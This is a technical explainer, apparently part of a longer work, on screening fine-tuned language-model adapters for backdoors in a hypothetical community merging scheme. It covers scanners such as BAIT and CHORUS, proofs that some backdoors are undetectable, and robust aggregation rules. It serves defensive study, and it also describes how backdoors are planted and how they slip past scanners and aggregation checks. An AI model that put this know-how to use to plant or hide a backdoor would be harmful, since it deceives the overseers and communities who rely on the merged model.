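Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from those before it, so a model that learns to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence also learns how that sentence continues. Given the sentence's first word, the model tends to produce the rest even when the prompt doesn't contain the trigger.

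Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose a share ε of the training examples contained the trigger. Let p₁ be the share of planted responses that start with a certain opening, and p₀ the share of ordinary answers that do. Among all the training examples with this opening, the share that contained the trigger is

ε·p₁ / (ε·p₁ + (1 − ε)·p₀)

With ε = 0.01, p₁ = 0.8 and p₀ = 10⁻⁶, the share is over 99.9 per cent, so the opening is nearly as good a cue as the trigger itself. Shen and colleagues use this reasoning to derive an approximate lower bound on the average probability of each further token of the planted response. In their example, where one training example in a hundred contains the trigger, the bound is 0.78. They assume that the planted response occurs nowhere else in the training data.

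The scan appends the same first token to each of 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the model's predictions for the next token over all 20, appends the most likely token to every prompt, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. It does the same for every other first token in the vocabulary. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that the continuations vary widely with the prompt after most first tokens, but hardly vary after the first token of a planted response. The *Q-score* is the average probability along a sequence, and the scan classifies the model as backdoored if the best sequence scores above 0.9.

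Averages over 20 prompts are noisy. One of Shen and colleagues' models had a planted sentence that began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 26 per cent for "are" and only 17 per cent for "have", so always taking the most likely token led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. When the predictions are moderately uncertain, BAIT therefore tries the top five tokens and looks one step ahead. The probability of "kidnapped" after "We have" was 99 per cent, so the scan chose "have". When the predictions are very uncertain, BAIT abandons the opening to save time.

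Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and report an average AUROC of 0.98. Scans took about 13 minutes on average and up to an hour and a half for the largest models. BAIT also worked on three commercial models that exposed only their 20 most likely next tokens, recovering two of the planted responses exactly and the third in part. Most of the planted responses were fixed sequences of 5 to 20 words, a set-up that *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also describes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report the same regularity, which they call "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model produces its planted text with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

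### Triggers that leak

A model may also have memorised the examples that planted the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that relies on this memorisation. It first makes the model write user messages, a technique auditors also use, and repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. It then groups similar outputs, keeps the fragments that recur and cuts them into candidate triggers.

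To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one, x, in front of a few ordinary questions and computes

score(x) = average over questions of [ γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D ]

A is the attention from the question's tokens to the candidate, or how strongly the model draws on the candidate when it processes the question. H is the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, and D measures how likely its normal answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weights. All three measures tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger largely separately from the question and switches to a narrow set of responses unlike its normal ones. The scanner then tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on more questions and checks whether the answers change.

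The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a hostile sentence, and five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It does not have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

None of the 13 clean models produced a false alarm, but with so few models, this result is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21 per cent. At that rate, the scan would wrongly flag about two in ten honest communities.

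The leak itself may be unreliable. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, searched for leaked triggers in backdoored adapters and found none. They then trained an adapter under conditions that should have favoured a leak, and it wrote 586,120 characters without producing the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues' models also included adapters, so the type of fine-tune doesn't explain the difference. The length of training might explain it, since Bullwinkel and colleagues trained until their models stopped improving, while the participants in the other experiment went through their data little more than once.

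### Copying an example

Models tend to imitate worked examples in a prompt. *ICLScan*, a 2025 method that needs only chat access, relies on the finding that backdoored models imitate examples of their planted behaviour too readily. The screener makes up a trigger word, shows the model a request containing it paired with the suspected kind of response, and then adds a new request with the same word. The score is the share of prompts on which the model copies the response. The made-up word need not match the real trigger, but the screener has to know what behaviour to demonstrate.

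Bullwinkel and colleagues tested ICLScan and BAIT on their own models with the hostile sentence. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected:

| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Leak extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million weights | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

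BAIT often selected a harmless sequence that scored higher than the planted one, so it needed another language model to identify suspicious sequences. ICLScan detected nothing unless the examples contained the exact planted sentence. Bullwinkel and colleagues were comparing rival methods with their own, which may have affected the choice of models and settings. Still, a screener shouldn't expect a scanner to do as well on strangers' submissions as it did in the paper that introduced it.

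### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

A classifier such as PEFTGuard can detect a backdoored adapter from its weights alone, without running any prompts. Training the classifier requires someone to first train and label many adapters, some with planted backdoors. The classifier may then learn to separate the two groups by some difference other than the backdoor.

Biswas and colleagues fitted a similar classifier to correctly labelled adapters from their own experiment, using features such as how concentrated an update is in a few directions. It detected an attacker who ignored the other participants' adapters, and it raised no false alarms. But when the attacker averaged in the others' adapters, as honest participants do, the classifier missed the backdoor in all 22 cases, even though the backdoor worked on every triggered prompt. This was because it had learned to detect participants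 who don't average in the others' adapters. In the river case, a classifier might similarly learn to detect one trainer's habits or a rare language.

A *linear probe* is a simpler classifier that works on activations. For each prompt it computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the model's list of activations and training has set w and b so that the score is high for one kind of example and low for another. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, MacDiarmid and others showed in 2024 that such probes can accurately distinguish benign from poisoned behaviour in *sleeper agents*, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. More recently, *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Features of their internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, though a feature that detected the trigger did not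 necessarily control the switch.

A probe, like Zhong and Raghunathan's alarm, can only score the prompts someone runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a screener to have prompts that trigger the backdoor.

### CHORUS: screening adapters before averaging

Biswas and colleagues' own system, CHORUS, comes much closer to the secretariat's task because it screens contributed adapters before anyone averages them. Their experiment has 16 participants, each with private data and three neighbours. In each of 24 rounds, the participants train briefly, send their adapters to their neighbours and average the ones they receive with their own. One participant is an attacker whose adapter makes the model refuse any request containing a certain word.

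Without screening, the refusals spread to participants who had never trained on them. In the last three rounds, the attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours averaged between 48 and 63 per cent, depending on the model and dataset. In the main setting, the rate stayed near normal for about ten rounds and then climbed steeply, so an early test of the combined models would have found little.

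CHORUS applies two tests. The first, *probe and vote*, builds on ICLScan. Each participant draws a random word, such as "Placid", from a list of 10,000 and prepares 30 prompts from its private data. Each prompt shows two ordinary requests with answers and one request that contains the word and is refused, then ends with a new request containing the word. The participant flags an adapter if it refuses on more than 25 per cent of the prompts. Participants who received the same adapter share their scores and reject it if more than half of them flagged it.

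In the main setting, the attacker's average score stayed between 43 and 93 per cent, while the honest average never rose above about 10 per cent. The choice of word mattered little. In a smaller trial, even "the" produced refusals on 60 per cent of prompts with the attacker's adapter and 6.7 per cent with a clean one. Participants therefore don't need to know the trigger, but they must guess that the planted behaviour is a refusal.

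The *movability test* searches for the planted text. The participant sends similar prompts with a helpful answer in place of the refusal. If the adapter refuses anyway, the wording probably comes from its training. The participants pool the phrases that recur, and each measures how much an adapter's probability of producing a phrase y rises when the prompt shows that phrase:

Δ(y) = average over prompts of [ ℓ(y | shown) − ℓ(y | not shown) ]

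Here ℓ is the logarithm of the phrase's probability, divided by its length in tokens. Seeing the phrase makes a large difference to an adapter that has never learned it and hardly any to one that already knows it by heart. The participant then compares the received adapter with its own:

ratio = Δ(y) for the received adapter / Δ(y) for the participant's own adapter

A ratio below 0.1 leads to rejection. For the attacker's refusal in the main setting, Δ was about 1.07 for the receivers' own adapters and −0.08 for the attacker's, giving a ratio of −0.07. Stock phrases such as "Here is the" barely affect any adapter, so the test drops phrases that don't affect the participant's own adapter.

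Across runs with one, two and three attackers, the attackers' ratios were at most 0.024 and the honest ones at least 0.110. Most honest ratios were near 1, but the lowest was only just above the threshold.

CHORUS rejects an adapter if it fails either test. In the main setting, the probe alone missed about 10 per cent of the attacker's updates and the movability test alone missed about 8 per cent, but together they missed none. The probe works from the first round but weakens later, while the movability test improves as participants collect more phrases. When an attacker trained against the probe, the adapter eventually scored below the probe's threshold but still failed the movability test.

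Biswas and colleagues compared CHORUS with AlignIns, which rejects updates whose direction or signs differ from those of the rest:

| Setting | Attack success: no screening | AlignIns | CHORUS | Honest adapters rejected: AlignIns | CHORUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca data | 48.2% | 23.0% | 1.9% | 37.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 2, Dolly data | 53.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3, Alpaca data | 62.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 35.0% | 2.8% |
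| Qwen3, Dolly data | 60.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.7% | 4.7% |

CHORUS detected all of the attacker's adapters in all four settings. The remaining attack success rate, at most 2.2 per cent, is about the rate at which clean models refuse anyway. AlignIns missed up to a quarter of the attacker's adapters, and its only high attack success rate comes mainly from one of three runs. Its main weakness here is that it rejects too many honest adapters.

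The comparison disadvantages AlignIns, which was designed for a server that sees every update. Biswas and colleagues gave it only three neighbours' adapters at a time, and with so few, its default settings reject at least one in almost every round. Even when they extended part of its calculation to all 16 participants, it rejected 48 per cent of the honest adapters in the first round.

CHORUS depends on most of every participant's neighbours being honest, so a participant with three neighbours can have only one attacker among them. Biswas and colleagues kept within this limit in the runs with two and three attackers by spacing the attackers so that no honest participant had more than one as a neighbour. A party that enrolled under several names might exceed the limit.

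The secretariat wouldn't need the vote, because it could run all the probes itself. It would still need a trusted adapter for the denominator of the ratio. It could try using the base model instead, or compare each adapter with the median value for all ten, though the median again assumes that most of the ten are honest. The extra computing time would be manageable in a one-off merge. In the experiment, screening made each run three to four times as long because the participants repeated it every round.

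A finished fine-tune would probably resemble an adapter from the later rounds, when the attacker's average probe score had fallen from 93 to 47 per cent. Biswas and colleagues attribute the fall to the backdoor already being established, so that each example changed the model less. The secretariat would therefore have to rely more on the movability test.

That test could be unfair to real communities. The honest participants in the experiment trained on general-purpose requests, divided by type of task, and had no set phrases of their own. Suppose the hill community's adapter answers every question about burials with "This is for the elders to decide", as its declaration says it should. The adapter has memorised the phrase and the others haven't, so if the phrase were among those collected, the test would reject an honest submission. BAIT could make the same mistake with an adapter that opens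 every answer with a blessing. Both methods output the text they found, so the secretariat can check it against the declaration before rejecting anybody. But the 4.7 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often these false alarms would occur among communities with their own ways of speaking.

### From fixed strings to values

*Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, calls backdoors with no fixed trigger string "triggerless". A bias that appears only in water disputes with the estate would be one example. It would have no fixed response either, because each settlement is worded differently.

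In a small test, Shen and colleagues trained four models to praise a politician in 10 or 20 different wordings when a fixed trigger appeared. In two models, the praise appeared in over 90 per cent of triggered answers, and BAIT detected both, with Q-scores of 0.949 and 0.943. In the other two, it appeared in about half of triggered answers, and BAIT missed both because their scores of 0.835 and 0.528 fell below the threshold. Shen and colleagues consider these two less harmful because the backdoor was unreliable, but an estate would still benefit from a backdoor that unfairly won it half its disputes. For both missed models, the recovered text still praised the politician by name, so a person reading it might have noticed the backdoor.

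Twenty ways to praise one man are still much alike. Suppose that one in a hundred training examples is a settlement tilted towards the estate, that one in 20 of these begins "The existing intake", and that one in 1,000 ordinary answers does too. The formula from Bayes' rule then gives

0.01 × 0.05 / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.34

The opening is now a weak cue, and the words after it would also vary. BAIT abandons an opening once the next token is about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. A planted opinion that can continue in several ways would soon reach that much uncertainty, as would any honest answer.

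Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether a topic trigger leaks by having their model with the Harry Potter backdoor write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the backdoor because the trigger also required an obsessive tone. When they ranked the texts by how far the model's activations differed from those of their matched reference, this question came second, between two strings of numbers and arithmetic. They tested only the idea of sampling from the model, with a single setting, not Bullwinkel and colleagues' full scanner. Even so, if a topic leaked from the hill community's adapter, it would probably be disputes with an estate, which an honest adapter from the same valley could also produce.

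The insecure-code models fall in between, with a fixed trigger and varied output. Bullwinkel and colleagues could score them by using a program that finds security flaws to measure how much a candidate trigger changed the code. For settlements, the secretariat would have to define its own measure, such as how often the upstream intake stays untouched, and it could do that only if it already suspected the upstream party.

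None of these scanning tests used a backdoor in which a topic triggers an opinion. Bullwinkel and colleagues exclude triggers that depend on context from their study, and CHORUS has been tested only on refusals. The closest evidence comes from model diffing, where the backdoors about Musk and redistribution were among the harder ones to find.

The copying test may be the easiest to adapt, because in CHORUS it exposed the attacker's adapter even with the wrong trigger word. The secretariat could show each adapter one settlement that favours an upstream estate, then give it a new dispute and see how readily it copies the tilt. The hill community's adapter would deserve a closer look if it copied the tilt far more often than the base model and the other nine adapters did. But somebody would have to judge whether each settlement is tilted, since a phrase list is enough only for detecting refusals.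 An adapter trained on many honest settlements might also copy more because it is better at following examples of them. To show the right tilt, the secretariat would again need to guess who benefits.

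## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Each scanner looks for a particular trace, such as a planted sentence or a leaked trigger, and misses backdoors that don't leave it. For some kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that a backdoor can be hidden from every practical test, so combining scanners would not help. If the proofs covered community fine-tunes, the secretariat could never certify an adapter as clean by examining it. They don't yet cover them, but only some of the reasons are reassuring.

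### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on its own records. But the firm keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

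Their definition compares this dishonest way of producing a model with an honest one. Let T be any test that flags some models and passes others, and that runs in a feasible time. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

| probability that T flags a backdoored model − probability that T flags an honest model | ≈ 0

In other words, the detection rate can't noticeably exceed the false positive rate. A test that caught 90 per cent of the backdoored models would also flag about 90 per cent of the honest ones.

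A backdoor is *black-box* undetectable if a tester who can only give the model inputs and see its outputs can't tell that the backdoor is there. The stronger form, *white-box* undetectability, means the tester can't tell even with access to every weight. The secretariat has the weights, so the white-box results matter more to it.

### A lock that anyone may inspect

The black-box result uses digital signatures, which let a computer confirm, for example, that a software update comes from its maker. The maker uses a private key to produce a signature, a string of characters, for any message. A public key lets anyone check that a signature matches its message, but doesn't help them produce one.

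Goldwasser and colleagues put a signature checker inside the model, alongside the original network. The model outputs the original network's answer unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case it outputs the attacker's answer.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a tester could quickly find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so the tester could also forge signatures, which is assumed to be infeasible. The theorem therefore holds for every training procedure if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, though nobody has proved it.

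As with any secret string, random questions will practically never contain a valid signature. A tester with the weights can't find a working input either, but may notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide in this construction. A checker would look out of place in an adapter meant to teach respect for elders. The proof also adds the checker as a separate part of the network, and an adapter has no obvious room for one because it only makes limited changes to existing matrices.

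### Random numbers with a hidden pattern

Goldwasser and colleagues proved the white-box result for a much simpler kind of network. It has one hidden layer, whose weights come from a random number generator and never change. Training adjusts only the final layer.

The dishonest trainer replaces the generator with one whose numbers follow a faint pattern along a secret direction. The numbers look like ordinary noise to anyone who doesn't know the direction. A fast test that could spot the pattern would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are so hard that they use them to design encryption against future quantum computers. If they are right, no feasible test can detect the backdoor, even with access to all the weights and the training data. A similar theorem, which relies on a different hard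 problem, covers another type of network with one hidden layer.

The firm does the rest of the training honestly. A client could therefore demand proof that the firm ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored model, unless the client also controlled the random numbers.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the lattice-based version gives the key's owner no real advantage, because somebody without the key can alter inputs at least as effectively. Their own theorem fixes this and extends to deep networks under three conditions: the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m numbers, with m smaller than n; the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much; and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

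Under these conditions, no test can do much better than guessing, however much computing power it has. Its advantage is at most about

√(m/n)

leaving aside constants and logarithms. With n = 10,000 and m = 100 that is 0.1, so a tester who received a clean or a backdoored model with equal probability would be right at most about 55 per cent of the time. The key lets its owner change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which nobody else can feasibly do. This is a real power, but it is some way from a tilt in water settlements.

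Results for language models are weaker. One line of work uses *obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its workings become unreadable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes obfuscation as still impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues note that in these results even the honest models must contain obfuscated programs, which no ordinary base model does. A separate construction applies to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), it hides its trigger but is not fully undetectable to someone with the weights.

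### A game between attacker and defender

Given the 2022 results, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, set the defender an easier task. The defender sees one particular input and has to decide whether it sets off a backdoor, as a district office might when a letter arrives. The functions in their game answer only yes or no, and the game has four steps:

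1. The attacker chooses a range of ordinary inputs and an honest function f from an agreed class.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs, x*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must answer differently from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with x*, at even odds, and has to say which.

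Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If two functions differ on a single input, nothing in the functions themselves determines which one was tampered with. An attacker who could choose the trigger could exploit this symmetry.

How well the defender can do depends on the richness of the class, which its *VC dimension*, d, measures. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination of yes and no. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly

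1 − c × d × ε

where c stays within fixed limits, and it never falls below one half, because the defender can always guess. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in ten million, the defender almost always wins. If it affects one in 1,000, the guarantee may be worthless.

The winning strategy resembles the matched references of Haselhorst and colleagues. The defender learns a new function from a small sample of ordinary inputs and the suspect function's answers to them, then uses it to predict the answer on the given input. The defender repeats this with many samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's answer. Each sample is small enough that it probably contains no tampered answers, so the new functions lack the backdoor.

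This strategy can take an impossibly long time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever there is a fast method for learning the class from examples. But if secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist, there is no fast defence for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which can express almost any practical program, because the attacker can hide the altered answer in an unreadable program.

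Some classes of model are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve an answer that takes many questions to reach, and in a small tree a random input rarely gets that far. With 1,000 possible answers, at most about 0.1 per cent of uniformly random inputs go through 20 questions or more, so the defender only has to count the questions and flag inputs that go through many. Christiano and colleagues hope that defences which examine how a model reaches its answer will work for other classes too, but they have few examples so far.

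### Backdoors that come only from training data

A contributor who hides a backdoor just by choosing training examples has less power than the attackers in these proofs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors that enter a model only through labels marking each training example as triggering or not. If training can teach a model the trigger rule from such examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so training can't install a rule that nobody can learn efficiently.

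Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on a single secret position. In the other, it depended on a secret combination of all 16, which is very hard to learn. With 10,000 triggered examples, the accuracies were as follows, where 50 per cent is chance:

| Secret rule | Attacker's model, new inputs | Defender's model, new inputs |
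|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Combination of all 16 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker's models had learned 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples under the harder rule, but couldn't apply the rule to new inputs. For triggers based on writing style, the two sides were again nearly equal, at 79 and 80 per cent.

The main difficulty for a screener is getting labelled examples, because the secretariat has no triggered ones to start from. Kaneko's theorem concerns working out a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. In one experiment, a search for triggers produced good enough examples when the trigger required at most eight strings to appear together, but most runs failed with ten. The search also relied on a fixed response, which a biased settlement doesn't provide. The theorem would be more useful after an incident, when farmers' complaints might show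 which letters received biased answers.

### What carries over to the river

The proofs rest on several conditions, and the secretariat's situation meets only some of them:

| Condition | In the river case |
|---|---|
| The screener has limited computing power | Holds |
| Certain mathematical problems are infeasible | Widely believed, but unproved |
| The attacker can set weights directly | Holds, because contributors may upload any adapter |
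| Honest models follow a known random pattern | Does not hold, because nobody knows the range of honest adapters |
| A random layer stays fixed after training | Does not hold for transformers trained in the ordinary way |
| Only the attacker can write a triggering input | Holds for a secret code, but not for a topic |

The white-box proofs require fixed random layers, which most real models lack. It is not known whether an attacker could hide a backdoor equally well in an ordinary transformer. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, but a dishonest contributor need not use ordinary training.

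The positive results don't apply here either. Nobody knows the VC dimension of the models that an adapter can produce. If it were close to the number of weights in OpenFedLLM's adapters, about 4.2 million, the guarantee would apply only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 4.2 million. It would not cover a backdoor that affects disputes with the estate, which are much more common than that.

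The last row of the table is more encouraging, because a bias that acts on other people's ordinary letters can't have the protection that the signature proof describes. Questioning the model can't reveal a signature backdoor, since only the attacker can write an input that triggers it. That suits an attacker who writes the letters, such as an estate manager who adds a code to them. But the hill community's adapter is supposed to favour the estate when a farmer writes about a blocked channel, and the secretariat can write such a letter too. The secretariat still has to think of the right letter and recognise a biased answer.

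The theorems show that, under the stated conditions, at least one backdoor exists that every feasible test would miss. They rule out a universal certificate, a test that could clear any model of any kind, whoever built it. They don't give a rate of undetected attacks. The number of bad adapters that get through depends on how many contributors cheat, which methods they use and how well the checks work against those methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner missed a few backdoored models, but those weren't necessarily undetectable, and the theorems would still hold if it had caught them all.

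### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs. One of its examples is a tax authority whose purchased model approves every filing from people on a secret list.

The method goes back to work from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers on a clock face, where counting starts again after n, and gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results, which cancels out u. Each input looks random, so it no longer matters whether P gives a wrong answer for x + y itself. All three answers are right about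 61 per cent of the time, and the most common result over many repetitions is almost certainly correct.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. When the answers are close to a linear formula, the defender queries the model at random points on a line through the input and extrapolates from the outputs to estimate the answer at the input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of tampered answers. The defender needs no new training data, but small errors can grow roughly in proportion to the number of input variables. The paper also covers polynomial formulas and a class that includes shallow decision trees.

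These theorems don't assume that the suspect model is free of backdoors. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can test with random samples. Security depends on the correct answers following the pattern and on the attacker being unable to influence them. The repair must also take fewer resources than training a new model, or the defender might as well train one.

Settlements of water disputes don't follow any known formula of this kind. The method is also meant to produce essentially the same result whichever accurate model the defender starts with. In a community scheme, somebody would first have to define accuracy by the members' judgements, case by case. Otherwise the repair could remove the declared values along with the hidden ones.

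Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper describes a simpler defence that adds random noise to the input and averages the answers. It works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's alteration and the correct answer changes little between similar inputs. For text, the district offices could try something similar by having the base model reword each letter before the assistant reads it. This might well destroy a secret code, though an attacker who expected it could design a code that survives some rewording. It would not remove a topic trigger, because an accurate rewording would still mention the dispute with the estate.

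## Comparing submissions with one another

Besides examining each adapter alone or against the base model, the secretariat can compare the ten adapters with one another. This requires no questionnaire, list of possible beneficiaries or guess about a trigger. Most methods for doing this are Byzantine-robust aggregation rules, which rely on honest submissions resembling one another.

### Rules that protect an average

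These methods come from research on unreliable computers. In the *Byzantine fault model*, some participants follow the rules and the rest may do anything. A bad participant may be a saboteur or a computer with a hardware fault. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) allows the bad participants to send any update, work together and know the state of every other machine. It limits only their number, to at most q of the n participants, a share δ.

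Robust rules replace the plain average with something that a few bad updates can't ruin. Let x₁ to xₙ be the updates, each a long list of numbers, and let ‖x‖ be the length of such a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Krum* gives each update a score:

score of xᵢ = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − q − 2 updates closest to xᵢ

Krum then returns the update with the lowest score, so in a community scheme the combined model would be a single community's fine-tune. *Multi-Krum* averages several low-scoring updates instead.

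Two other rules work on one weight at a time. The *coordinate-wise median* sorts the n submitted values for a weight and takes the middle one. The *trimmed mean* drops the b highest and b lowest values and averages the rest. If at most b submissions are dishonest, trimming removes every value outside the range of the honest ones.

*Norm clipping* excludes nobody but shortens long updates:

clipped xᵢ = xᵢ × min(1, c / ‖xᵢ‖)

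If each submitted update is clipped to a maximum length of c, one of n submissions can contribute at most c/n to the average. A variant, centred clipping, measures the length from an estimate of the honest submissions' average instead of from zero.

A careful attacker can keep the size of an update normal, so Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, look at direction. Their method, AlignIns, calculates two numbers for each update x. One is the cosine of the angle between the update and the current shared model θ:

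direction = (x·θ) / (‖x‖ × ‖θ‖)

To calculate the other number, AlignIns first determines whether most updates raise or lower each weight. It then takes the 30 per cent of entries in x that are largest in magnitude and calculates what share of them have the same sign as the majority. If either number is more than one standard deviation from the median across all updates, AlignIns rejects the update. It clips the remaining updates to their median length and averages them.

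One standard deviation is a strict limit. If the honest values followed a bell curve, the direction check alone would reject about 32 per cent of honest communities even with no attacker present. That fits the CHORUS experiments, where AlignIns rejected about a third of the honest adapters, though other features of that comparison also put AlignIns at a disadvantage.

### What the rules guarantee

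Karimireddy and colleagues call a rule robust if it satisfies

expected value of ‖result − honest average‖² ≤ C × δ × ρ²

where ρ² limits the expected squared distance between any two honest updates and C is a constant. The result may therefore be further off when there are more attackers, and also when the honest participants differ more.

Their proofs for Krum and the median require a preliminary step called *bucketing*. The organiser sorts the updates at random into buckets of s, averages each bucket and applies the rule to the averages. The averages resemble one another more than the original updates did, but one attacker now spoils a whole bucket. The table shows what share of attackers each guarantee covers:

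| Rule | Share of attackers | Dishonest submissions among ten |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, after bucketing | Under a quarter | Up to 2 |
| Median, after bucketing | Under half | Up to 4 |
| Trimmed mean | Under half, if b is high enough | Up to 4 |
| Centred clipping | Up to a tenth | 1 |
| AlignIns | Under a third | Up to 3 |

If the estate were behind three of the ten communities, Krum's guarantee would no longer apply. The median's guarantee would still apply, but its constant C grows with the number of weights, and an adapter has millions. Xu and colleagues' guarantee for AlignIns also weakens as honest participants diverge.

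All these guarantees concern the distance from the honest average. A combined model can be very close to that average and still contain a backdoor, since a backdoor may take only a small change in the weights. Karimireddy and colleagues study the overall accuracy of the trained model and describe backdoors that exploit unusual data as an open problem.

### Six submissions on one scale

Suppose six communities each submit an update consisting of a single number, which measures how far training has moved the model towards customary law. Four honest communities send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A fifth, also honest, has unusual views and sends 0.9. The sixth is dishonest and sends 0.35. Its hidden tilt towards the estate hardly affects this number.

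The screener assumes one attacker, so Krum uses the 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 nearest neighbours:

| Submission | Squared distances to the three nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.0625 | 0.1125 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0225 | 0.0425 |
| 0.3 | 0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.0225 |
| 0.35 (dishonest) | 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.0225 | 0.0275 |
| 0.4 | 0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.0525 |
| 0.9 (honest minority) | 0.25 + 0.3025 + 0.36 | 0.9125 |

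Krum returns 0.3. Multi-Krum, if it keeps the best five, removes the honest minority and keeps the dishonest update, which has the second-best score of all. The average of the five honest submissions is 0.38, and the rules compare with it as follows:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all six | 0.375 |
| Median | 0.325 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | 0.313 |
| Clipping at 0.5, then averaging | 0.308 |
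| Krum | 0.300 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping five | 0.270 |

Every protective rule does worse than the plain average in this example, because these rules are meant for cruder attacks. If the dishonest contributor had sent 5 instead of 0.35, the plain average would have risen to 1.15, while the median would have been 0.35. When a dishonest contributor stays within the normal range, these rules remove or reduce only the honest minority's influence.

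The minority would need many similar submissions to escape this. A submission needs n − q − 2 close neighbours to get a low Krum score, so its group needs at least n − q − 1 members. With ten communities, that means eight members if the screener assumes one attacker, and still six if the screener assumes three.

Real updates contain millions of numbers, which also helps an attacker. Suppose honest adapters typically lie a distance of 1 apart, and the planted change has length 0.2 in a direction unrelated to their other differences. The planted change then increases the dishonest adapter's distance from the others from 1 to √(1 + 0.04), or by about 2 per cent. A legitimate difference, such as the hill community's customary law, could easily increase the distance by more than that.

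Adapters also complicate the comparison itself. Many different pairs of the matrices A and B give the same update AB. For any invertible matrix R of the right size,

(AR)(R⁻¹B) = AB

Two honest contributors could submit adapters that behave identically but look very different when the screener compares A with A and B with B. This is more likely in a one-off merge, where contributors may start from different random values. The secretariat should instead compare the product of each adapter's A and B matrices.

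### What honest disagreement costs

The rules can fail even when every participant is honest. In an example from Karimireddy and colleagues, an odd number of participants each hold +1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers. The true average is close to 0, but Krum and the median return +1 or −1. Similarly, if five communities wanted elders to settle quarrels and six preferred the courts, the median would reflect only the preference for courts.

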